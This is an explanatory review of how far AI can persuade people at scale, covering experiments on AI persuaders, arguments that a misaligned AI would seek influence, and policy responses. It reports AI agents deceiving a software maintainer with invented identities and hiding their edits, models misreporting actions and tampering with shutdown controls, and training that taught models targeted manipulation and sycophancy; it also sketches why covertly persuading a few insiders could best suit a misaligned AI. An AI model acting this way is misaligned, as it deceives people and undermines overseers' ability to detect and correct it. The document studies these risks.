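# Large-Scale Persuasion by Advanced AI Systems: Feasibility and Limits

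## What large-scale AI persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Large-scale AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what many people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce language and can converse on almost any subject. Advertisers, political campaigns and propagandists have long tried to persuade whole populations, but they have had to choose between sending millions of people the same message, as with a leaflet, and answering objections one household at a time, as a canvasser does. A language model can answer objections in as many conversations as someone is willing to pay for.

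*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In the paper's own experiments, AI systems shifted opinions more than expert human persuaders did. Researchers disagree about how far such a result extends to whole electorates or societies, partly because they use the same words and units for different things.

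### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most research on AI uses "persuasion" to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. Influence is a broader term that also covers removing someone's options by force. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and deception is manipulation that works by giving people false beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) both nest the terms this way. Both also contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, the open use of reasons and evidence that the listener is free to examine and reject.

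Suppose that 90% of patients survive an operation, and a surgeon wants a patient to agree to it. The surgeon persuades rationally by giving the odds, explaining the alternatives and answering questions, and deceives by claiming that 99% survive. The case is harder to classify if the surgeon mentions the 90% survival rate but not the 10% death rate, knowing that patients seem to agree more often when they hear the odds put that way. Every word is true and the patient has no false belief about the odds, but the wording has influenced a decision that should have depended on the odds.

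*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reviews philosophers' disagreement over whether this surgeon manipulates patients. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence can count the framing as manipulation, since patients rarely notice it, but they have trouble accounting for nagging and guilt trips, which the target does notice. Those who define it as trickery have to identify a fault in the patient's state of mind, such as an unwarranted feeling of safety. Some defenders of the surgeon argue that he has to give the figure in one form or the other, so choosing a form cannot be manipulative. A counterexample is a passenger on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival misses the interview. He is not excused just because passengers cannot help bumping into each other.

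The same trouble arises with arguments that use only true and relevant facts. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna arguing with Bob about abortion. She withholds some true facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", but only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission. People expect a salesperson to give one side of the case and can look elsewhere for the other. By this test, the same one-sided list of facts could be ordinary advocacy from a chatbot that a campaign openly runs as its own, and manipulation from an assistant that people take to be neutral. Breakey also requires that the speaker sincerely hold the conclusion, which is awkward to apply to a model that will argue either side on instruction. Jones and Bergen,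 who give the selective use of facts as their example, think there may be no clear line here.

Deception is also hard to define because many definitions require an intent to mislead, and researchers disagree on whether language models have intentions. Jones and Bergen therefore count anything that induces false beliefs as deception, including innocent errors. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can produce the truth but produce falsehoods when their rewards or instructions favour them. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) likewise leaves intent out of its definition of AI persuasion. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend to convince him of this.

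Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses "persuasion" far more broadly, to include relationship-building, capturing attention and discovering new ideologies. By that definition, Linch's best guess was that current AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. This estimate is lower than experiments on single conversations suggest, mainly because Linch saw so little effect outside those experiments.

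### Whose goal the persuasion serves

Discussions of AI persuasion often conflate two cases. In the first, an operator uses AI to persuade people. An operator is the person, company, campaign or state that deploys and instructs an AI system, such as a party seeking votes, a charity seeking donations or a gang running a scam. In the second, a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, persuades people because their beliefs or actions help it reach those goals. Jones and Bergen make a similar distinction between misuse and misalignment, but "misuse" is too narrow a name for what operators do, since a health ministry whose chatbot answers questions about vaccines is also an operator.

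A candidate's reason for wanting votes is obvious, but the claim that an AI system would seek influence for itself needs an argument. The audiences may also differ. A campaign has to persuade many people, while a misaligned AI might gain more from persuading a few, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets. Remedies differ too, because a court can fine an operator who uses AI to persuade, but a misaligned AI's operator may be among the people it misleads.

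The cases differ in where the goal comes from, not in who chooses the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes software that tries many versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever one most increases a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. The software may select a version that anyone would call manipulative if a human designer had picked it. Although no human picked that version, the goal still came from the operator.

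Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a model a covert goal with two versions of the instructions. One version told it to use specific manipulative techniques, while the other omitted the techniques and told it not to deceive. The comparison provides evidence about how a model pursues a goal it is given, but not about whether it would develop such a goal unprompted. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have the same limit because the researchers told each model what to argue for.

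### How researchers measure an effect

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, usually online and for pay, assign them at random to a message or a conversation, and then question them. Field experiments also assign people at random, but study them in the course of their ordinary lives.

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on political attitudes used a typical design. Participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each of them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, ChatGPT-4o on a non-political topic. Afterwards, they rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is the average difference in final rating between participants who talked with a persuader and those in the control group, adjusted here for each person's initial rating.

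People's ratings can change through carelessness or second thoughts, and without a control group, a before-and-after comparison would count those changes as persuasion. If participants could pick their own partner, those most open to changing their minds might choose the AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, provided that people do not drop out at different rates. In two of the four studies, fewer people left the AI conversations than the human ones. The team recalculated the results to allow for this, and the AI's advantage remained.

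Control groups differ between studies, which makes raw effects hard to compare. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their effect is only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared American voters who talked to a pro-Harris model with others who talked to a pro-Trump one. The share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group than in the pro-Trump group. It was 2.1 points higher than in the pro-Harris group's own earlier answers. The 3.1-point figure also includes the pro-Trump model's effect on the voters who talked to it.

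"Percentage point" is itself a source of confusion. On an agreement scale it means one unit out of 100. For vote choice it means one person in every hundred. In an experiment where Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give away part of a £1 bonus, it meant one more penny per participant. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by "10 percentage points or more" in many cases. It is easy to read this as one voter in ten switching sides. But Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference on a scale from 0 to 100, and an average shift of 10 on such a scale is compatible with almost any number of switchers. Take three groups of ten people, and let 50 be the line between opposing and supporting:

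| Group of ten | Before | After | Average shift | People who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponents | all at 20 | all at 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Mild opponents | all at 45 | all at 55 | 10 | 10 |
| One convert | all at 0 | one at 100, nine at 0 | 10 | 1 |

A 10-point shift goes with 10% changing sides only in the last group. An average shift of 10 points could also come from six people moving 20 points towards the message and four moving 5 points away from it. Careful studies therefore report the share who switch separately. In the first two studies of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved agreement by about 14 points on average relative to the control group, while 48% of the initial opponents who talked with AI ended up supporting the stance. Some of these opponents would have switched sides on a second rating without any persuasion, so measuring the effect of AI would require subtracting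 them from the 48%.

Shifts measured in points can't be compared directly between a study that used a seven-point scale and one that used a hundred-point scale. Researchers therefore divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations. On a more divisive issue, with a standard deviation of 40, the same shift is only 0.25. A standardised effect can therefore be small either because the shift was small or because people's opinions varied widely.

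Participants can give a rating without acting on it, so some studies also measure behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money. Hackenburg and colleagues reported separately how many people donated and how much the donors gave, since either could raise the total. Lin and colleagues' experiments measured vote choice, which falls between attitude and behaviour because participants said how they would vote if the election were that day, but nobody observed them voting.

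None of these measures separates honest persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, and they count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict how much people changed, so one cannot infer from the size of an effect whether the persuasion was honest or manipulative.

### From one conversation to a whole society

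An effect per conversation is only one ingredient of influence over a population. A rough accounting looks like this:

*total influence ≈ people reached × share who engage × effect on each × part that lasts − what opponents undo*

The people reached are those the persuader can get a message to despite identity checks, spam filters and a limited budget. The share who engage are those who read or reply instead of scrolling past. Survey experiments largely leave both untested, because they pay people to take part. Participants in the experiments of Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which is one reason Nature Asia (2025) calls the effect in real political settings unclear. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of exposure in its estimates and treats the difficulty of exposing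 people at scale as the main present obstacle.

The effect per person is the average persuasive effect among those who engage. The lasting part is the fraction of that effect that remains when it matters, such as on polling day. Researchers estimate it by questioning the same participants again weeks or months later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did this after one month. Rival campaigns, fact-checkers, sceptical friends and other AI systems arguing the opposite can undo some of the effect.

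Because the first four factors are multiplied together, a value near zero in any of them keeps the total small, however skilled the persuader. The formula is crude, partly because its factors are not independent. People willing to discuss politics with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than those who refuse, so an effect measured in paid volunteers may not apply to other people. The formula also leaves out repeated conversations and people who pass on their new opinion to others. Because it counts everyone persuaded equally, it suits an election better than a decision made by ten officials.

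Three disputed questions bear on this chain. The first is whether AI systems would have reason to persuade, which matters at the start of the chain. Operators plainly have reasons, but a misaligned AI with nothing to gain from influence would reach nobody, however well it could argue. The second is whether competing persuaders would cancel each other's effects, which bears on the subtraction. The third is foresight, or how well people can estimate all the terms, above all the effect on each person, for a system more capable than any they have tested. Foresight affects whether rivals, regulators and overseers prepare soon enough to undo any of the persuasion's effects.

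## Whether AI systems would have reason to persuade people

The usual argument that an AI system might seek influence over people applies even if nobody built it to want influence. It starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals, because an agent seeks them for the sake of something else. Money is a familiar example for humans, and continued operation would be one for an AI agent, according to this argument.

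### From any goal to influence over people

In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It could not play if somebody unplugged it, and it would play little if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play more and better chess, so it also has a reason to acquire them, even at others' expense. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons.

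Omohundro assumed that the robot plans consistently. He borrowed the economist's model of an agent with a utility function, which scores how desirable each outcome is. The agent picks the action with the highest expected score. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Omohundro expected that a system able to rewrite its own software would find and fix such inconsistencies.

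Persuasion is not on his list. To reach it, the argument needs people to stand between the system and the things that would help it. The premises are roughly these:

1. The system has a goal that outlasts the current task, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Continued operation, an unchanged goal and more resources would help it succeed.
3. People control some of these things. They can switch the system off, retrain it, or give it money and access.
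4. Persuading those people would gain the system more than any other route, after allowing for the risk of discovery.
5. Nothing else that the system values, such as honesty or people's welfare, outweighs the gain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the link to persuasion explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, he lists social manipulation among the six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world, along with hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. The AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. Out-arguing a paid volunteer in a survey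 experiment falls far short of that, but the five premises require only that persuasion is sometimes the system's best move.

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns the difference between what would help an agent and what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's best-known statement of instrumental convergence, from 2012, conflates the two. Even if certain things would help with a wide range of goals, intelligent agents will not necessarily pursue them, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

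Thorstad mainly disputes a much stronger claim, that AI agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. An AI could have reason to mislead an auditor about a test result without wanting to rule anyone, much as people who would never rob a bank will shade the truth in a job interview. His case against catastrophe therefore leaves room for a good deal of self-serving persuasion. The restraint in the bank example still applies, since an AI has a reason not to manipulate people if it values something that manipulation would damage.

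Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines the best-known attempt, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Their imaginary agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. They define the power that an agent has in state s as

*Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]*

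Here V is the total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, R is the reward for being in s, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to collect future reward, averaged over those reward functions. Subtracting R excludes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

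Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. Shutdown comes first in only 6 of the 24 ways to rank the four from best to worst, so an agent that cares mainly about where it ends up would avoid shutdown under three quarters of the rankings. With a hundred states, it would avoid shutdown under 99% of them. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

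Thorstad's objections to this are good. Power, as the theorem defines it, is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales can use it too. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. By the same counting, most ways of shuffling the rewards now favour Dreamland. If that result seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is also a poor guide to how agents regard shutdown. Moreover, an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and training does not choose rewards by shuffling.

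In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. His results support only part of Bostrom's list. The agent would have some bias towards keeping its desires as they are, as Bostrom expected, and some bias towards choices that leave less to chance. The second bias may make persuasion slightly less attractive, since people's reactions are relatively hard to predict. Taken together, this work makes it plausible that a single-minded agent with far-reaching goals would want to stay in operation, but it provides little evidence about whether developers will build such an agent.

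### What trained systems do

Even the opening premise may not be true of present models. A chatbot that answers a question about tax has no obvious goal that outlasts the conversation, and Thorstad notes that it is unclear whether AI agents have and optimise goals at all. He also thinks the stock examples of machines with disastrous goals depend on simple systems that take instructions literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is some evidence of what the model understands but weaker evidence of how it would act, because a model can give a good answer in a chat and behave differently when a task gets difficult.

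*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models behaved on seven workplace computing tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or finishing an analysis before a machine's scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or tampering with the shutdown controls. In most versions of the tasks, the shortcut broke the rules. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

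The researchers varied one feature of the tasks at a time to find out what drives the behaviour. When they blocked the official procedure, shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it did not help with the task. In most of the cases the team confirmed from the transcripts, the model had tried the official procedure first.

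So usefulness does matter, as the instrumental argument predicts, but here it was usefulness for the immediate task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. None of the shortcuts involved persuading anyone, although some models misreported what they had done. One said the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer. A supervisor who believed that would still have been misled even if the model was not deliberately deceiving anyone, which the researchers consider possible.

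### When persuasion beats the other routes

Suppose that some future system does have a lasting goal. It still needs a reason to persuade people when it could pay them, do such useful work that they hand over access willingly, break into computers, or build what it needs for itself. A rough score for each route is

*net gain = (chance it works × value of the goal) − (chance of discovery × loss if discovered) − cost*

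An AI system has reason to persuade people if it would gain more than it would lose, and if the net gain is larger than that of the best alternative. A misaligned AI has a lot to lose. If its developers discover what it is doing, they can shut it down or retrain it, and it would then lose both what it sought through persuasion and everything it might have gained later.

The chance of discovery grows with the size of the audience. If each person has a chance r of reporting the attempt, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 2%, the chance is about 6% with three people, just over half with 35, and nearly 100% with 1,000. The table combines this formula with invented values for the other quantities. Achieving the goal is worth 100 units, and discovery means a loss of 300. In the first row, each insider has a 20% chance of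 agreeing, and only one needs to agree.

| Route | Chance it works | Chance of discovery | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly persuade three insiders | 49% | 6% | 1 | 30 |
| Do good work and ask openly | 25% | 0% | 5 | 20 |
| Pay a contractor | 60% | 10% | 15 | 15 |
| Break into a computer system | 50% | 15% | 2 | 3 |
| Persuade 1,000 members of the public | 70% | about 100% | 5 | −235 |

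Which option has the highest net gain depends on the numbers used. If the chance of discovery for the break-in fell from 15% to 5%, its net gain would rise to 33 and the system would have no reason to talk to anyone. The gap between the top and bottom rows would remain under most changes. Someone trying to win a national election has to persuade a great many people, because a single vote is worth almost nothing. A misaligned AI may need permission from only one engineer, and each further person it approaches adds risk without adding much gain.

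The result is different for an operator with nothing to hide. A political party that runs a chatbot under its own name loses nothing if the campaign is discovered, so the public campaign's net gain rises from −235 to 65. That would be the highest net gain in the table even if every other route were also free of risk. This is a reason to expect mass persuasion mainly from operators, and targeted persuasion from any AI that pursues goals its developers would oppose.

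Two factors could change this arithmetic. A more skilful persuader would presumably arouse less suspicion, so r would fall as ability rose. An assistant that already advises millions of people could also slant its answers slightly without approaching anyone new, and each user would see only their own conversation. However, repeating a slant across a million conversations would leave much more evidence than persuading one engineer in private, because somebody could compare the transcripts.

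Each alternative to persuasion has a weakness. An AI could pay people to act without changing their minds, and a contractor need not know who the client is, but the AI needs money and the payments leave records. Useful work requires no deception, but it earns trust slowly and stops helping once people ask what the access is for. Hacking avoids human judgement only where no human has to approve the next step.

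An AI system might also work through other people's ambitions. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a blog post, suggests that an AI seeking power could choose a few human proxies and help them take over a country. A friend of the author objected that societies, unlike software, notice a new exploit and push back. The author replies that some historical figures succeeded anyway. That is true, but far more would-be rulers failed, so we can't estimate the chance of success from the successful cases alone. The author expects an AI to find much quicker paths in any case.

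How long AI systems would have reason to persuade people depends on who does the physical work. At present people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres, so an AI that needs those things needs somebody's cooperation. If machines could do all of this work, human consent would be less useful to such a system, and building what it needs itself would become the better option. In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's book, the AI pretends to be nice while it prepares, then acts openly once it no longer needs to pretend. Persuasion would keep some value as long as people could still interfere, and all of its value for a system whose goal concerned people's opinions, such as being liked.

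### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

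In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to agree. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent deceptive messages to other people. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

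The agent turned to persuasion when a person controlled the next step. It targeted a few people who mattered to the task and concealed what it was doing, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The comparison of routes would suggest this pattern. In another case that month, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). That incident centred on computer infrastructure and involved no comparable approach to individuals.

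AISI, as the operator, had given its agents their goal but did not want the method they used. It attributes the deception mainly to persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent had everything it needed and behaved the same way. The testers had also allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and given no instruction against deceiving people. OpenAI told reporters that such conditions do not reflect ordinary use. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of how often agents would deceive people elsewhere.

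An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and reused accounts that it had left behind. This looks like a plan that outlasted a single run, but all of the agents were working on the same exercise. Better evidence of a lasting goal would be, for example, a model that kept pursuing the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, but the maintainer would have been deceived in either case.

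### Training that rewards approval

A system can also learn to manipulate without having any far-reaching goal. After a language model has learned from text, developers adjust its behaviour in a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The raters can judge only what they see and how it strikes them, so a false or flattering response that pleases them gets the same reward as a good one.

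In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on feedback from users played by other language models. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers trained the model on the result, and the cycle repeated. The conversations included therapy-style chats, help with bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

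Within a few cycles, the model had learned harmful behaviors in all four settings. In the therapy chats, it encouraged users to act on destructive urges. When the booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful option, and on politics it agreed with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

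Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to treat those users differently and behaved properly with the rest. Suppose, to simplify, that 98% of users approve only of good advice and 2% only of harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone good advice wins approval 98% of the time, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement wins it 2% of the time, but a model that gives each group what it approves of wins it every time. Training therefore rewards telling the groups apart, even though nobody asked for this. In the main version, the background text made the susceptible users easy to spot by hinting that they were gullible, but the result held without the hint.

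Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both did poorly. One was to mix standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in therapy chats. The other was to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the outright lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models.

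These models are now several generations old, and no real users took part. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. The experiment shows that training on user approval can teach a model targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but it did not measure how many real users would.

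A milder version reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please at the expense of truth or good judgement. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

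OpenAI's own checks had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and relied on the users' reactions. The trial had the same flaw as the training because both depended on what users liked. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed.

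*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for when training on approval makes a model more sycophantic. Sycophancy grows with further optimisation if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the highly rated ones that the model already produces. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers to mistaken users agree with the mistake, but 50% of its highest-rated answers do. Training that favours the highest-rated answers will push the overall share above 30%. If only 20% of the highest-rated answers agreed with the mistake, the same training would push the share below 30%. Whether RLHF increases sycophancy therefore depends on which answers are rated highly.

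Measurements of sycophancy in language models are mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that some models were sycophantic before any preference training, and a later attempt that failed to reproduce this with OpenAI's models. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training made sycophancy worse, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. In another study it reviews, models endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

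Some evidence also suggests that persuasion can spread from one topic to another. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on a narrower set of examples, using only persuasive texts about harmless subjects. The model became more inclined to persuade people on controversial and harmful topics without being prompted to. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards persuasive traits did not reliably have that effect. A company that trains a sales assistant could therefore end up with a model that also tries to persuade people on unrelated topics, though it would not necessarily succeed.

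A system that learns to please pushes each user further towards what that user already thinks. Across a population, many of these pushes point in opposite directions, so they do not amount to a common cause. The harm to individuals can still be serious. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, cites reports of people whose chatbots kept affirming an increasingly delusional account of events. If training for approval does push everyone in one direction, it is most likely towards using and trusting the product more, which serves the company that sells it.

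### Operators' motives and what restrains them

Sellers want customers, and chatbot providers want users who come back. Williams and colleagues note that companies can collect user ratings for free and that training for satisfaction or engagement suits their commercial interests. Political parties want votes, donations, and high turnout among their supporters or low turnout among their opponents. Governments want their citizens to comply with policies, sometimes for good reasons such as vaccination, and may want to win sympathy or create division abroad. These motives predate AI, so the reason to use it depends on whether it serves them better than older methods. For a campaign, that depends largely on the cost per persuaded voter.

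Fear of discovery restrains some operators much more than others. A political party loses little if voters learn that they are talking to a chatbot, while a foreign government posing as local citizens loses most of the persuasive effect, and perhaps its accounts, if exposed. A company that sells an assistant risks its reputation, which helps explain why OpenAI withdrew a version that users had seemed to like. The models themselves offer limited protection, since earlier studies cited in *Emergent Persuasion* found that many comply when asked to persuade users of harmful beliefs. An operator who runs a downloadable model on its own computers can also ignore a provider's terms of use.

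The leading companies have taken different approaches to persuasion in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they must do before release. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, but dropped it in the April 2025 revision. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Under that revision, a high score for persuasive ability would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards. A few weeks later, after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, as grounds for blocking a launch. That commitment applies more clearly to a model that deceives its users unprompted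 than to one that argues very well on behalf of a paying customer.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. It therefore addresses operators, and the framework deals separately with models that might undermine human control. In practice, it is hard to decide when a model has crossed the threshold, because the manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted were an unreliable guide to how much people changed.

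Unlike these policies, the European Union's AI Act binds companies by law. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

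A chatbot that openly argues for a party with true but one-sided facts would probably fall outside the ban, because it is hard to show either impaired judgement or significant harm. The Act instead classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The therapy model of Williams and colleagues would be much more likely to fall under the ban if a company released it. Its developers could argue that nobody had designed it to manipulate anyone, and the word "purposefully" in the ban gives that argument some support. But the ban applies to a technique's effect as well as its objective, which suggests that good intentions would not be a complete defence. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security, so it largely does not cover state propaganda that counts as either.

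## How strongly one conversation with an AI changes views and actions

AI is now good at persuading people who have agreed to talk to it. In the best experiments, one text conversation with a leading AI model moved opinions on a policy by about 13 points out of 100 on average, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters and about 5 for ordinary members of the public. AI also got more people to sign petitions and give away small sums. But most of the change in opinion disappeared within months, and nearly all of the evidence comes from paid volunteers.

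### From rough parity to a lead over humans

In 2025, the combined evidence still showed no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

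The results behind that average varied widely. The team estimated that about three quarters of the variation between the comparisons came from real differences between the studies, and the rest from chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the literature search ended in May 2025. Seven tested a single written message, so the model could not answer objections. Two measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their minds.

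Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the differences between studies. But none of the three was significant by itself, and a statistical model with several factors can fit 12 data points well by chance. These factors are likely reasons for the disagreement, but the analysis does not establish that they are.

In an early version of one of the seven studies, AI was already more persuasive than humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers. While they worked, a partner in a live chat tried to steer them to one of the answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. The partner was randomly assigned to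 argue for the right or wrong answer.

When Claude argued for an answer, the quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human argued for it. Both figures include people who would have picked that answer anyway, so only the gap between them measures Claude's advantage. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the partner argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when the partner argued for the wrong one. It may have been smaller for right answers partly because 85% of people already chose the right answer when a human argued for it, which left Claude little room to do better.

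The human persuaders in this study had money at stake but no special skill. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the humans did not. Liu and colleagues link this to participants discovering that the AI was unreliable. Most other experiments allow only one conversation on each topic, so their participants don't have that chance to learn.

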